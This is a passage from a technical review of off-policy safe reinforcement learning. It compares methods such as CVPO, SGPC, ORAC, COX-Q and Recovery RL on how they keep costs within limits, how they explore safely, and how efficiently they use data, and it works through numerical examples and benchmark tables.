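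In the second step, the learner raises the policy network's probability of each action in proportion to *q*, as in ordinary supervised learning. A second cap on the divergence, $\varepsilon_M$, limits how much the network changes at once. This step ignores cost, so the new policy may still exceed the limit if it has moved only part of the way from 50% to 25%.

The first step needs at least one distribution that meets the limit and lies within $\varepsilon_E$ of the current policy. If none exists, λ grows without bound. Once the policy meets the limit, making $\varepsilon_M$ smaller than $\varepsilon_E$ ensures that the next round can undo a bad fit, because the old, safe policy still lies within $\varepsilon_E$ of the new one.

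There is also a bound on how far one fit can push the cost over the limit, but it is too loose to be useful. With γ at 0.99, $\varepsilon_M$ at 0.001 and a largest average cost advantage of 0.05 in any state, the bound allows the cost to exceed a limit of 2.5 by about 27.

The experiments compared CVPO with SAC, TD3 and a third off-policy algorithm, DDPG, on five navigation tasks, with ten training runs each. All three baselines used PID control, and all methods had critics of the same size, trained by the same rule, so the difference in results comes mainly from the policy update. CVPO kept to the cost limit better and varied less than most of the other methods. In the last fifth of training, even the upper quartile of its costs was below the limit.

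Removing the cap $\varepsilon_M$ made the agent break the limit on a button task and lowered reward on two others. But the tasks used fixed layouts of goals and obstacles, which probably made the costs easier to learn than in the standard tasks. CVPO also needs more computation, because it samples many actions in each state and solves an optimisation problem for every batch.

### A second multiplier that does not fall

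SGPC keeps the ordinary λ and adds a pull towards safer actions. For each state in a batch, Liu and colleagues take the policy's action *a* and generate 15 random variations of it on the speed-limited tasks, or 63 on the navigation tasks. They score each change Δ*a*, including no change at all, by

$$0.1\,\|\Delta a\|_1+\max\big(0,\;Q_c(s,a+\Delta a)-d\big)$$

and choose the lowest score. The first part is the total size of the change, and the second is the estimated excess over the limit, after the learner has recentred the critic on recent measured costs.

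With a limit of 5 and an estimated cost of 5.4, leaving the action alone scores 0.4. A change of total size 0.2 that lowers the estimate to 5.1 scores 0.12, which is 0.02 for the change plus 0.1 for the cost still over the limit. A change of 0.5 that lowers it to 4.9 scores 0.05, the lowest of the three, so the learner chooses it. If the original estimate had been 4.9, leaving the action alone would have scored 0, and the policy would not have been pushed toward a different action.

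The policy loss then includes μ times the distance between the policy's action and the chosen one. The second multiplier, μ, follows the rule

$$\mu\leftarrow\mu+\eta_\mu\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D}\big[\|\Delta a\|_1\big].$$

A distance is never negative, so μ can only rise or stay the same. When the policy gets under the limit, the pull disappears because Δ*a* is zero, but μ keeps its value. If the policy goes back over the limit, the pull returns at full strength, whereas λ would have to build up again. With the speed-limited tasks' step size of 0.0001, an average change of 0.2 over 100,000 updates raises μ by 2.

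The agent never carries out the adjusted actions, but the learner uses them as training targets and to update λ. In the example, λ falls because the adjusted action has an estimated cost of 4.9, even though the estimate for the policy's own action is 5.4. The pull from μ must then make up for the weaker penalty. A multiplier that cannot fall also keeps any increase caused by an early error in the critic.

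Liu and colleagues compared versions of SGPC built on SAC and TD3 with five off-policy baselines: SAC and TD3, each with either an ordinary or a PID multiplier, and CVPO. They trained each method five times per task and tested every policy on 100 episodes. The table shows average results for three of the methods at a limit of 25.

| Task | SAC-Lag: reward | SAC-Lag: cost | CVPO: reward | CVPO: cost | SAC-SGPC: reward | SAC-SGPC: cost |
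|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,331 | 22.1 | 1,659 | 10.7 | 2,886 | 7.0 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,322 | 195.3 | 1,988 | 19.2 | 2,658 | 0.0 |
| Hopper | 932 | 17.1 | 1,244 | 10.8 | 1,121 | 4.0 |
| Walker2d | 921 | 27.1 | 2,144 | 14.8 | 2,831 | 1.5 |
| Humanoid | 5,974 | 0.5 | 3,006 | 2.1 | 6,006 | 0.0 |
| PointGoal1 | 20.6 | 21.3 | 26.8 | 24.9 | 25.6 | 12.6 |
| CarGoal1 | 34.8 | 25.9 | 34.3 | 23.5 | 31.8 | 13.0 |
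| PointButton1 | 32.6 | 26.9 | 32.4 | 25.1 | 29.4 | 14.4 |

Both versions of SGPC kept the average cost under the limit on all eight tasks. On Walker2d, SAC-SGPC earned three times the reward of SAC-Lag at a small fraction of the cost. This fits the idea that a policy has more time to learn good safe behaviour once it stops crossing the limit. On CarGoal1 and PointButton1, SAC-SGPC had about half the cost of SAC-Lag, but its reward was 9% and 10% lower. On PointGoal1, it had a lower cost and a higher reward than SAC-Lag, though CVPO and SAC-PID earned slightly more reward. On the half-cheetah, TD3-Lag had a higher reward and a lower cost than the TD3 version of SGPC.

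SGPC often ends with a cost far below the limit, so part of its advantage could come from aiming for a lower cost. Tests at stricter limits on the ant, hopper, Walker2d and PointGoal1 help check this. On PointGoal1, TD3 with a PID multiplier and a limit of 15 earned a reward of 24.4 at a cost of 11.5, close to what SAC-SGPC achieved with a limit of 25, so lowering the limit of a simpler method gave much the same result. On Walker2d, no baseline came near SAC-SGPC's combination of reward and cost at any of the three limits.

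The stricter limits also revealed the baselines' swings. At a limit of 5, each of the four SAC and TD3 baselines exceeded it on three of the four tasks, and TD3-Lag averaged a cost of 390 on the hopper. CVPO exceeded the limit only on PointGoal1, with a cost of 7.3. Both SGPC versions met the limits of 15 and 5 on every task. But SAC-SGPC's reward on PointGoal1 dropped from 25.6 to 19.4 at a limit of 15 and 18.7 at a limit of 5, with standard deviations of about 10. These figures would be consistent with one of five training runs failing.

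In the ablations, Liu and colleagues removed the pull but still let the critics score the adjusted actions. On Walker2d, SAC-SGPC's reward then fell from 2,831 to 861 and its cost rose from 1.5 to 14.0, so most of the benefit seems to come from the pull. Using only the guided loss, without the ordinary policy loss, kept the reward at 2,869 but raised the cost to 51.3. They did not test a μ that can fall, so the results support using the pull but don't show that its multiplier should never decay.

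Sampling more candidate actions did not reliably reduce SAC-SGPC's cost. On the hopper, the cost was 4.0 with 16 candidates, 41.9 with 64, 18.9 with 256 and 1.0 with 1,024. The standard deviation at 64 was 72, so variation between training runs may explain the pattern. This variation also makes small differences elsewhere in the comparison hard to trust.

### One critic behind all four

A steadier multiplier does not make the cost estimates more accurate. Even when PID control uses measured episode costs, the policy relies on the critic to learn which actions would lower the cost. If the critic has missed a hazard, a larger λ makes the agent avoid other places more strongly. The SAC version of the method by Yu and colleagues has the same weakness, because it sets λ from recent episodes but trains the policy with a cost critic.

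Even when CVPO solves its problem exactly, errors in the critic's cost estimates can lead it to the wrong answer. In the example with a bold and a careful action, suppose the critic puts both costs 0.5 too low, at 3.5 and 1.5. The current half-and-half policy then appears to have a cost of exactly 2.5, so CVPO would leave its true cost at 3. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists better cost estimates as an important problem for future work.

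SGPC picks the action with the lowest of several scores, so it may favour actions that score low because of the critic's errors. The effect is limited, because nearby actions tend to have similar errors and going further below the limit doesn't improve the score. Still, an action that looks safe only because of an error can become the target that μ pulls the policy towards.

Of the papers that introduced these four remedies, only the one by Wu and colleagues reports how far the cost estimates were from measured costs during training. The lower and steadier costs in the other papers show that the policies behaved better, but they don't show how much critic error the methods can tolerate.

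## What limits harm while the data are being collected?

An off-policy learner can end up with a safe policy after a dangerous training run, because its cost limit applies to the policy being trained and not to the actions the agent takes to collect data. Some methods restrict exploration, and others use a cost critic to block or change risky actions before the agent takes them. Both approaches have reduced violations in tests, but they rely on a learned estimate of danger, which is least accurate early in training, when the agent has encountered few hazards.

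### A limit that misses the data collector

Even if the agent collects data with the policy it is training, the early versions of that policy add to the total harm. Suppose the cost is the number of steps the agent takes inside hazards, and the limit is 25 per episode. If the cost falls steadily from 60 to 20 per episode over the first 1,000 episodes, the policy ends up within the limit, but the agent has taken 40,000 steps inside hazards, 15,000 more than the limit would have allowed.

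A separate exploration policy can widen the gap between the estimated cost and the cost incurred while collecting data. Suppose the trained policy would cost 20 per episode, but a bolder policy collects the data and costs 60. The cost critic's targets draw each next action from the trained policy, so an accurate critic estimates the trained policy's cost. If that estimate is below the cost limit, the multiplier λ falls, regardless of the 60 incurred during collection. A learner that sets λ from measured training costs, as OmniSafe's SAC-Lag does, would respond to the higher cost, but only by making the trained policy more cautious than it needs to be.

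### Optimism about reward

A bolder exploration policy can still be useful. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons, both for ordinary reinforcement learning. First, SAC and TD3 train the policy on the lower of two reward estimates. If that estimate has a false peak, the policy settles on the peak and its actions become less varied, so the agent stops trying the actions that would expose the error. Second, SAC samples equally on both sides of its central action, although recent policies have probably already explored one side.

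Their method, OAC, explores where the reward might be high. It adds a multiple of the critics' disagreement to their mean, as CAL does for cost. Two estimates of 9 and 11, for example, give an optimistic estimate of 14 at a weight of 4. OAC then moves the centre of the action distribution in the direction *g* in which this estimate rises fastest:

$$m_E=m_T+\sqrt{2\delta}\,\frac{\Sigma g}{\sqrt{g^{\top}\Sigma g}} .$$

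Here $m_T$ is the centre of the trained policy, $m_E$ is the centre of the exploration policy, and Σ is the covariance matrix that describes the spread of both. The constant δ caps the KL divergence between the two policies, which forms a trust region. For a single steering angle with a standard deviation of 0.2 and δ at 0.5, the formula moves the centre by one standard deviation, or 0.2, towards the higher estimate, however steep the estimate is.

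The agent uses the shifted distribution only to choose actions. The critics' targets and the policy update still use the lower estimates, so the optimism doesn't inflate the values directly. The trust region keeps learning stable and makes disastrous actions less likely, but OAC has no cost critic, so it may well explore a route through a hazard if that is the shortest way to the goal.

### Optimism about cost as well

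*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea to worst-case SAC. Its method, ORAC, shifts actions towards high reward and low cost, using optimistic estimates of both. For cost, it subtracts a multiple of the critics' disagreement from their mean, so disagreement makes ORAC more likely to try an action that CAL's policy would avoid. Leaving the CVaR aside, the four critics in the earlier example give an optimistic cost of 3.29 at a weight of 1, compared with a pessimistic bound of 4.35 under CAL.

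ORAC also adjusts the weight on cost at every step. It uses the same rule as CAL's augmented Lagrangian, with *c* set to 1, but applies it to the optimistic cost estimate in the current state. If that estimate is far enough below the limit, the weight is 0 and the agent explores for reward alone. In the paper's formula, the new centre starts four standard deviations from the old one, at an action the trained policy would almost never choose, and the shift shrinks to zero over training.

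Optimism about cost can correct a cost estimate that is too high. McCarthy and colleagues demonstrate this in a small maze with two routes to the goal and a cost limit of 5. The long route always has a cost of 4. The short route normally has a cost of 2, but this rises to 20 when a guard is present. If the guard appears in 15% of episodes, the short route has a mean cost of 4.7, so it meets the limit on average but exceeds it in the worst 5% of episodes. A risk-averse agent should therefore take the long route.

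SAC-Lag took the short route in all ten training runs, which its limit on mean cost allows. Worst-case SAC found the long route in 60% of runs and ORAC found it in all of them. When the guard was present in only 10% of episodes, worst-case SAC found the long route in 30% of runs and ORAC in 80%. In its failed runs, worst-case SAC took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues think it overestimated the cost of the long route and so never explored it enough.

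On standard navigation tasks, the gains were much smaller. The cost limit of 10 applied to the average of the worst half of episodes. On PointGoal1, ORAC earned a reward of 34.2 and worst-case SAC earned 33.8, with almost the same cost. On PointButton1, ORAC lowered the cost from 11.9 to 9.6, under the limit, while reward fell from 14.2 to 13.9. Both costs had standard deviations of about 3, so the difference is weak evidence of an improvement. In a simulation of a building's energy use with random power cuts, ORAC had a clearly better reward than worst-case SAC, and both met the limit.

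All these results describe the trained policy. McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC "does not guarantee safe exploration" and is designed to be safe once training is over.

### Choosing a direction that harms neither goal

COX-Q, by Li and colleagues, keeps the optimistic shift but adds rules for its direction and size. Its quantile critics supply the optimistic estimates. In each state, the agent first compares the mean cost estimate for its central action with the limit. According to the main text, the agent explores for reward alone if the estimate is within the limit, but the printed algorithm still subtracts λ times the cost gradient in that case.

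If the estimate is over the limit, the starting direction is $g=g_r-\lambda g_c$, where $g_r$ and $g_c$ are the directions in which the optimistic reward and cost estimates rise fastest. The agent then checks that moving along *g* would neither lower the reward nor raise the cost:

$$g_r^{\top}\Sigma\,g\ge 0,\qquad g_c^{\top}\Sigma\,g\le 0 .$$

If one of these conditions fails, the gradients conflict. The agent then replaces *g* with the closest direction that meets both.

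Take a robot whose action is a pair of numbers, turning and drive force, each with a spread of 1. Suppose $g_r$ is (1, 3) and $g_c$ is (0, 2), so driving harder raises both reward and cost, while turning raises only reward. With λ at 0.5, the starting direction is (1, 3) − 0.5 × (0, 2) = (1, 2). Its effect on cost is 0 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 4, which is a conflict. Removing the part of the direction that lies along $g_c$ gives

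$$(1,2)-\frac{4}{4}\,(0,2)=(1,0),$$

so the robot should turn without driving harder. This raises the reward and leaves the cost unchanged.

A large λ can cause the opposite conflict. At λ = 3, the starting direction is (1, −3), which lowers the cost but also the reward, by 8. Removing the part along $g_r$ gives (1.8, −0.6), which lowers the cost by 1.2 and leaves the reward unchanged. With a positive λ, the starting direction can fail at most one of the two conditions.

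### Cutting the step

The second rule limits how far the action moves. Let η be the full step that the trust region allows, $Q_c$ the mean cost estimate for the central action, and *s* the slope of that estimate along the chosen direction. The permitted step is

$$\eta^*=\begin{cases}\eta & \text{if } s<0,\\ \min\big(\eta,\ (d-Q_c)/s\big) & \text{if } s>0 \text{ and } Q_c\le d,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

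If the limit is 10, the predicted cost is 9 and the slope is 2, a full step of 1 would raise the predicted cost to 11. The rule therefore cuts the step to (10 − 9)/2 = 0.5, which brings the predicted cost to exactly 10. If the predicted cost is already 11, the step is 0 when the slope is 2, but when the slope is −2 the agent takes the full step and the predicted cost falls to 9.

With a step of 0, the robot still acts, following the trained policy without the extra shift, and that policy may itself be over the limit. The prediction also covers only one shifted action followed by the trained policy, but the agent shifts its actions throughout the episode. Many small shifts could add up to more cost than any single prediction shows.

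The two rules also don't fit together well, because they use different cost estimates. When the first rule removes a rise in cost, as in the turning example, the optimistic estimate has zero slope along the new direction. The second rule uses the slope of the *mean* estimate, and if that is also exactly zero, the step is 0. In practice the two slopes will differ slightly, and when the cost is over the limit, this small difference determines whether the step is full or zero.

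Li and colleagues note a related problem near the best policy, where the direction shrinks towards zero and keeps changing sign. The shift then acts as extra noise. They therefore also adjust the size of the trust region, using the measured cost $\bar c$ of recent data, put on the same scale as the limit:

$$\delta\leftarrow\min\big(\bar\delta,\ \max(0,\ \delta+\eta_\delta\,(d-\bar c))\big).$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the largest region size allowed and $\eta_\delta$ is a small step size. At the published step size of 0.0001, a cost that stays 2 over the limit for 1,000 updates lowers δ by 0.2. This update follows the paper's description rather than its printed objective, which has the opposite sign and would enlarge the region when the cost was too high.

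This adjustment is the only part of the exploration rule that doesn't depend on the critic, so it can respond when the critic misses a hazard. But it takes effect only after the agent has incurred the cost, and it reduces exploration everywhere, not just near the hazard.

### Where the rule made a difference

On the speed-limited tasks, Li and colleagues compared COX-Q with two variants that used the same critics, one with ORAC's exploration rule and one with no special rule. ORAC's rule and COX-Q's own rule both raised the training cost, but COX-Q kept it below the limit. COX-Q's training cost levelled off near the limit from the middle of training onward, while that of each competing method went higher on at least one task.

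The choice of exploration rule mattered little in the navigation tasks. The gradients conflicted in fewer than 10% of cases during the first 200,000 steps, and in fewer than 2% on PointPush1, so COX-Q rarely had anything to correct. Li and colleagues attribute this to the sparse obstacles and to gradients that are close to zero most of the time. The early policy also exceeded the limit, which kept the exploration step small.

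The driving tests should produce more conflict, because their limit was so close to zero that the agent exceeded it throughout training. Li and colleagues trained each of five methods once per scenario for 512,000 steps and then tested it on 2,000 drives. CPPO-PID is an on-policy method based on PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier. In this test, ORAC used the same type of critics as COX-Q, so comparing the two mainly shows the effect of the exploration rule. Unsafe events in training are collisions and driving off the road.

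| Method | Overtaking: test collisions | Overtaking: unsafe events in training | Intersection: test collisions | Intersection: unsafe events in training | T-junction: test collisions | T-junction: unsafe events in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPO-PID | 331 | 3,697 | 183 | 4,969 | 195 | 5,513 |
| SAC-Lag | 194 | 1,570 | 33 | 1,755 | 55 | 1,965 |
| CAL | 186 | 1,544 | 23 | 739 | 36 | 1,675 |
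| ORAC | 97 | 3,215 | 18 | 3,589 | 28 | 3,837 |
| COX-Q | 99 | 1,665 | 12 | 1,123 | 21 | 1,794 |

COX-Q had between 48% and 69% fewer unsafe events in training than ORAC. In 2,000 test drives that involved overtaking, ORAC had 97 collisions, but it also failed to finish 887 of the drives because it ran out of time. COX-Q had 99 collisions in the overtaking test and never ran out of time.

CAL had fewer unsafe events in training than COX-Q in all three scenarios. COX-Q had about 7% or 8% more when overtaking and at the T-junction, and 52% more at the intersection. CAL has no optimistic exploration and acts on its own cautious policy. In the tests after training, however, COX-Q had a little over half as many collisions as CAL.

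The on-policy method had the most unsafe events in training and the most collisions in testing. It collects data with the policy it trains, but that does not make the policy safe while it is still learning. Also, 512,000 steps are few for on-policy learning.

All five methods far exceeded the limit during training. Even if drives had lasted only 50 steps, the agent would have made about 10,000 of them, and the limit would have allowed ten unsafe events. COX-Q's lowest count was 1,123. Li and colleagues had switched off the trust-region adjustment because it would have shrunk exploration to nothing if the cost stayed over the limit. The experiment therefore tests how COX-Q handles conflicts, but not whether it can hold training cost to a limit. Each method was trained only once, so the small differences between COX-Q, CAL and SAC-Lag in two of the scenarios could easily be due to chance.

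### Vetoing or changing an action

An older approach lets the policy explore but checks each action before the agent takes it. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a task policy, which learns only from reward, and a separate recovery policy. A cost critic, trained on replayed data, estimates the discounted probability that the task policy's proposed action will lead to a violation. If the estimate is above a threshold, the recovery policy, which learns to reduce this probability, acts instead.

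Before training, Recovery RL collected examples of violations by steering the agent towards obstacles, and gave them to the critic and the recovery policy. In six simulated tasks, it had 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method, and on a real surgical robot it had about three times as many. When violations occurred, the recovery policy had usually taken over already, so in those cases it acted too late or chose bad actions.

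In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) have the agent redraw an action, up to 100 times, until its estimated risk is below a threshold. If no draw passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. They also train the critic, which estimates the risk, to overestimate it. An extra term in the critic's loss raises the estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the buffer, so untried actions look more dangerous than familiar ones. The approach cut failure rates during training by up to half compared with earlier methods.

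*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (Yu, Xu and Zhang, 2022) introduces SEditor, which corrects a proposed action instead of vetoing it. SEditor trains one policy to propose an action $\hat a$ and a second, the editor, to output a change $\Delta a$. The agent carries out $\hat a+2\Delta a$, clipped to the permitted range. For example, if the proposed drive force is 0.8 and the change is −0.3, the robot uses 0.2. The editor learns to lower the estimated long-run cost while reducing the estimated reward as little as possible.

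Yu, Xu and Zhang tested SEditor with a limit of one violation per 2,000 steps, a fiftieth of the usual rate. It clearly beat the other methods on seven of twelve navigation tasks and did about as well as they did on the other five. The robot had a more precise distance sensor than the standard one, because a robot with blind spots could not have met such a strict limit. Yu, Xu and Zhang say that an agent without prior knowledge can meet the limit only in the long run and cannot avoid all violations while it explores.

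### What to store after a correction

When a guard changes an action, the replay buffer can store either the action the policy proposed or the one the agent carried out. For example, the task policy may propose moving towards a hazard, and the recovery policy may steer the agent away. Thananjeyan and colleagues stored the proposed action to train the task policy and the executed action to train the cost critic. Without this relabelling, the task policy kept proposing blocked actions and rarely completed the task.

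With relabelling, the reward critic learns that "pushing on" is followed by a safe turn, which is true only while the guard is active. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), which trains policies to work without a guard, instead trains the policy on the executed actions, because critics can overvalue unsafe proposals whose consequences the guard prevented.

Frequent corrections can also disturb the critic. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), training gradually diverged, with a large critic error, when it used a controller that abruptly took over from the policy. The paper attributes this to sudden jumps in the stored data between the policy's behaviour and the controller's, and proposes blending the two more smoothly. Ju and colleagues add a loss that keeps the policy's proposals close to the corrected actions, which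 should make corrections rarer.

### A guard that has seen little danger

A critic learns to recognise danger from examples of it, but it has few examples at the start, when the policy is least safe. A new network's risk estimates may be close to zero everywhere, so a guard that blocks actions with an estimated risk above 0.1 would let nearly every action through. The agent then has to fail before the guard can work. Bharadhwaj and colleagues say that zero failures are impossible if the agent learns about failure only from its own experience. Even with the permitted failure rate set to zero, their agents failed quite a few times at first, which they blame mainly on errors in the early critic. Failures dropped after about 500 episodes.

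COX-Q has the same weakness because its rules for direction and step size assume accurate cost estimates. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these rules do not effectively control the cost incurred during data collection while the critics are unreliable.

When a guard works well, the agent stops collecting examples of the actions the guard blocks, which leaves another gap in the data. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a critic whose buffer holds only the actions of a safety policy. The critic learns how safe those actions are, but is later used to evaluate task actions that its training data barely cover.

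Information from outside the training run helps limit harm. Recovery RL performed much worse without the examples of violations. Freezing the critic and the recovery policy after pretraining reduced performance less. On one task, 1,000 stored steps were enough. Somebody still has to cause those violations, but can do so under supervision. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), an agent with a pretrained critic had almost no violations while it learned to drive around a simulated map. With a critic that learned during the run, the agent still had some violations, but 87% and 83% fewer than the two unguarded methods that also solved the task.

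*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) treats uncertainty as a reason to intervene. Its critic estimates both the risk and how much evidence supports that estimate. A recovery policy takes over if the risk is high or the evidence is limited, which can stop an action that ORAC might have tried. In two simulated tasks and on a real robot that learned to insert a USB plug, SEVI had 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than guards based on recovery policies alone. It needs recorded failures and human demonstrations of recovery, and Shithil and Liu do not claim that it prevents every violation.

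Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) prove in *RECREG* that a guard with a recovery policy can keep the chance of any violation in an episode below a chosen level, provided that it judges every action's risk correctly. They divide the permitted risk among the steps. For a 5% risk over 1,000 steps, each action may add only 0.005%, so the guard has to recognise a danger of 1 in 20,000. A critic trained on a few thousand steps is unlikely to be that precise. One version of RECREG learns such a critic from experience, but its estimates become correct only as training converges. The version that guarantees safety from the first step needs the environment's transition probabilities in advance.

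## How much data does reuse save, and at what price?

In most published comparisons, off-policy methods earn more reward than on-policy methods from the same number of steps, often two to five times as much on navigation tasks. It is harder to say how much data they save, because few studies train the on-policy methods until they stop improving. Training more intensively on the same data can raise reward further, but it takes far more computation and does not by itself bring cost under the limit.

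### The same number of steps

Liu and colleagues ran CPO and a second on-policy method, CUP, for as many steps as they ran their off-policy methods. CUP first improves the policy for reward and then moves it back towards the cost limit. The table gives average reward and cost for six of the eight tasks, with a cost limit of 25.

| Task | Steps | CPO: reward / cost | CUP: reward / cost | SAC-Lag: reward / cost | SAC-SGPC: reward / cost |
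|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1 million | 2,369 / 35.2 | 2,164 / 51.5 | 1,331 / 22.1 | 2,886 / 7.0 |
| Walker2d | 1 million | 1,520 / 44.9 | 2,136 / 119.4 | 921 / 27.1 | 2,831 / 1.5 |
| Humanoid | 3 million | 5,393 / 1.7 | 3,966 / 13.8 | 5,974 / 0.5 | 6,006 / 0.0 |
| PointGoal1 | 3 million | 7.1 / 19.4 | 9.9 / 18.5 | 20.6 / 21.3 | 25.6 / 12.6 |
| CarGoal1 | 3 million | 12.1 / 29.6 | 17.2 / 11.9 | 34.8 / 25.9 | 31.8 / 13.0 |
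| PointButton1 | 3 million | 12.0 / 31.1 | 6.9 / 24.4 | 32.6 / 26.9 | 29.4 / 14.4 |

SAC-SGPC earned more reward than both on-policy methods on five of the six tasks. The exception was the hopper, where CUP earned 1,386 and SAC-SGPC earned 1,121. Because SGPC also pulls the policy towards safer actions, SAC-Lag better shows the effect of reuse alone. On the three navigation tasks, SAC-Lag earned between two and almost five times as much reward as the on-policy methods, with costs close to CPO's.

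On the ant and the walker, SAC-Lag earned less reward than either on-policy method. TD3-Lag, which reuses data in the same way, earned 2,540 and 2,680 and met the limit on both. So on these tasks, the choice of base algorithm mattered at least as much as the choice between old and fresh data.

Even with fresh data, the on-policy methods also exceeded the limit, CPO on six of the eight tasks and CUP on two, compared with four for SAC-Lag. New episodes show whether a policy is over the limit, but the learner still needs enough rounds of updates to correct the policy. If CPO gathers 20,000 steps per round, as PPO-Lag does in the tests by Ji and colleagues, a million steps allow only 50 rounds.

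Liu and colleagues similarly note that the learning curves of CPO and CUP were still improving on several tasks when training stopped, so these methods may need more steps to stabilise. In the benchmark by Ji and colleagues, PPO-Lag did about as well on the ant and the walker as SAC-SGPC did here, so on-policy learning can do well on both tasks.

### More steps for the on-policy methods

Wu and colleagues ran five on-policy methods for 5 million steps each to show their eventual performance. On each task, CAL earned about as much reward as the best of them in far fewer steps. None of the on-policy methods met the cost limit on every task. One of them, IPO, adds a penalty that grows steeply as the cost nears the limit. It earned more than CAL on several navigation tasks but clearly less on the speed-limited ones.

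These results suggest a large saving but don't quantify it, because the paper shows learning curves and doesn't report how many steps each method needed to reach a given reward. The clearest figure is still from the power-grid study by Wang and colleagues, where the off-policy method needed about a fiftieth as many samples as CPO, though on a task far simpler than controlling a robot.

Zhang and colleagues compared their adaptive ensemble with five on-policy methods on nine tasks. On the five speed-limited tasks, the SAC version earned 5% to 35% more reward than the best on-policy method that met the limit. On the other four, it earned 2.1 to 4.8 times as much. The gap was largest, 3,636 against 763, on a task in which an ant earns reward for running in circles without leaving a safe zone.

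The main text gives no step budget for the on-policy methods, so the size of these gaps is hard to interpret. On the circle task, CPO and PPO-Lag earned only 116 and 123, which could mean they had barely begun to learn.

Kim and Oh came closer to testing reuse alone, because off-policy TRC directly extends their on-policy method, TRC. They compared the two on two locomotion tasks, three navigation tasks and a simulated Jackal, a wheeled robot. The off-policy version had a higher score and fewer total violations on all six. The score is the total reward divided by one plus the number of violations, so the first violation halves it. On a real Jackal, neither version had any violations in ten test episodes.

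Worst-case SAC, which also reuses old data, gained no advantage from it in the same experiments on the simulated Jackal and a four-legged robot, where it learned policies that did not move at all. Kim and Oh attribute this to unstable training caused by the multiplier.

Li and colleagues compared COX-Q with four on-policy methods on navigation tasks, using settings that OmniSafe recommends for runs of a million steps. The on-policy methods kept to the cost limit but earned much less reward than the off-policy ones.

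An agent that learns in fewer steps can do less total harm even if it is further over the cost limit during training. Suppose the limit is 25 per episode. An on-policy agent that trains for 5 million steps, or 5,000 episodes, and stays exactly at the limit accumulates a cost of 125,000. An off-policy agent that needs only 1 million steps, or 1,000 episodes, but averages a cost of 60 per episode accumulates 60,000. Its average would have to reach 125 for the totals to be equal. A designer who cares about total harm would choose the off-policy agent, but could not use it if every episode's expected cost had to stay within the limit.

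### Problems with the comparisons

Most of these studies trained each method five or six times per task, and Li and colleagues trained theirs ten times. That many runs can establish the large differences but not the smaller ones. On the ant, CPO earned 1,038 more than SAC-Lag, with standard deviations of 587 and 1,789. If we cautiously assume that all of that variation comes from differences between the five training runs, the gap has a standard error of about 840, so chance could easily explain it. On PointButton1, SAC-Lag's lead of 20.6 over CPO has a standard error of only about 3.2.

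Here too, averages don't show how bad individual episodes were. CPO's cost on CarGoal1 averaged 29.6, slightly over the limit, with a standard deviation of 108.5. If the car had spent 6 of the 500 test episodes entirely inside a hazard and the others had averaged a cost of 18, the mean and standard deviation would be almost exactly the same, and nearly all of the excess would come from about 1% of episodes.

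These papers' results are also hard to combine because their task set-ups differ. On PointGoal1, Liu and colleagues set the limit at 25, while Zhang and colleagues set it at 3. Kim and Oh gave the robot the goal's position directly and replaced the binary cost with a smooth one that rises as the robot nears an obstacle. Wu and colleagues set each speed task's limit at half the speed of a PPO agent trained for a million steps without constraints.

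Tuning may also favour the new method in each paper. Wu and colleagues had to tune CVPO themselves for the speed-limited tasks, because the original paper did not report results on those tasks. Li and colleagues found no settings that made the original ORAC stable on the speed and driving tasks, so they rebuilt it with their own critics. Both decisions were reasonable, but the baselines' designers might have got better results.

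Li and colleagues also cite the benchmark published with OmniSafe as evidence that off-policy methods struggle to satisfy cost limits, both while collecting data and afterwards. But when Liu and colleagues tested OmniSafe's implementations of SAC-Lag and CPO, CPO broke the limit more often. Both findings may be right, because an on-policy method can bring its cost down over a long training run, whereas a biased cost critic can stay biased however long training lasts.

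### More updates from each step

The *update-to-data ratio* is the number of training updates the learner makes per environment step. With a batch size of 256, raising the ratio from 1 to 20 increases the average number of times the learner draws each stored transition from 256 to 5,120.

Wu and colleagues ran CAL at a ratio of 20 on most tasks, 10 on the humanoid and 40 on the half-cheetah. They left most of the other off-policy methods at their lower default ratios, and CVPO made one update for every two steps on the speed-limited tasks. Their main comparison therefore mixed the effects of CAL's design and extra training.

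In tests at ratios of 1, 10 and 20, the other methods earned more reward at higher ratios but kept to the cost limit no better, whereas CAL still controlled its cost. This supports the claim that CAL's design matters, though the tests covered only two tasks.

Extra updates bring a critic closer to its targets, but they do not correct targets that are too low. In the earlier example, a small error in every target pulled a cost estimate from 5 down to 0.5. A higher ratio would only make the estimate reach 0.5 in fewer steps. CAL compensates by adding a safety margin to the estimates.

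The ratio also affects the multiplier, because CAL adjusts λ at every update. Suppose the cost estimate stays 1 above the limit for 10,000 environment steps and the step size is 0.0005. λ rises by 5 at a ratio of 1 and by 100 at a ratio of 20, even though the agent has collected the same amount of cost data. The policy could become extremely cautious before new episodes show that it doesn't need to be.

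This may be partly why Li and colleagues had to run CAL at a ratio of 1 to keep it from becoming too conservative. They attribute CAL's original success at a ratio of 20 to denser cost signals, such as the robot's speed.

That explanation fits the speed-limited tasks better than the navigation tasks. Wu and colleagues describe the cost on PointButton2 as sparse, yet CAL did well there at a ratio of 20. The two studies also used different discount factors for navigation, 0.99 and 0.975. Changing only the ratio on the same binary-cost tasks would show how much the ratio matters.

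The extra computation is easier to work out. SAC-Lag trains three critics per update, whereas CAL trains six on the speed-limited tasks and eight on the navigation tasks. At 20 updates per step, CAL makes 120 or 160 critic updates per step, about 40 to 53 times the 3 that SAC-Lag makes at one update per step. A designer might accept this if each step risks damaging a robot, but in a fast simulator, collecting more data could take less computing time.

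### Batch size and buffer length

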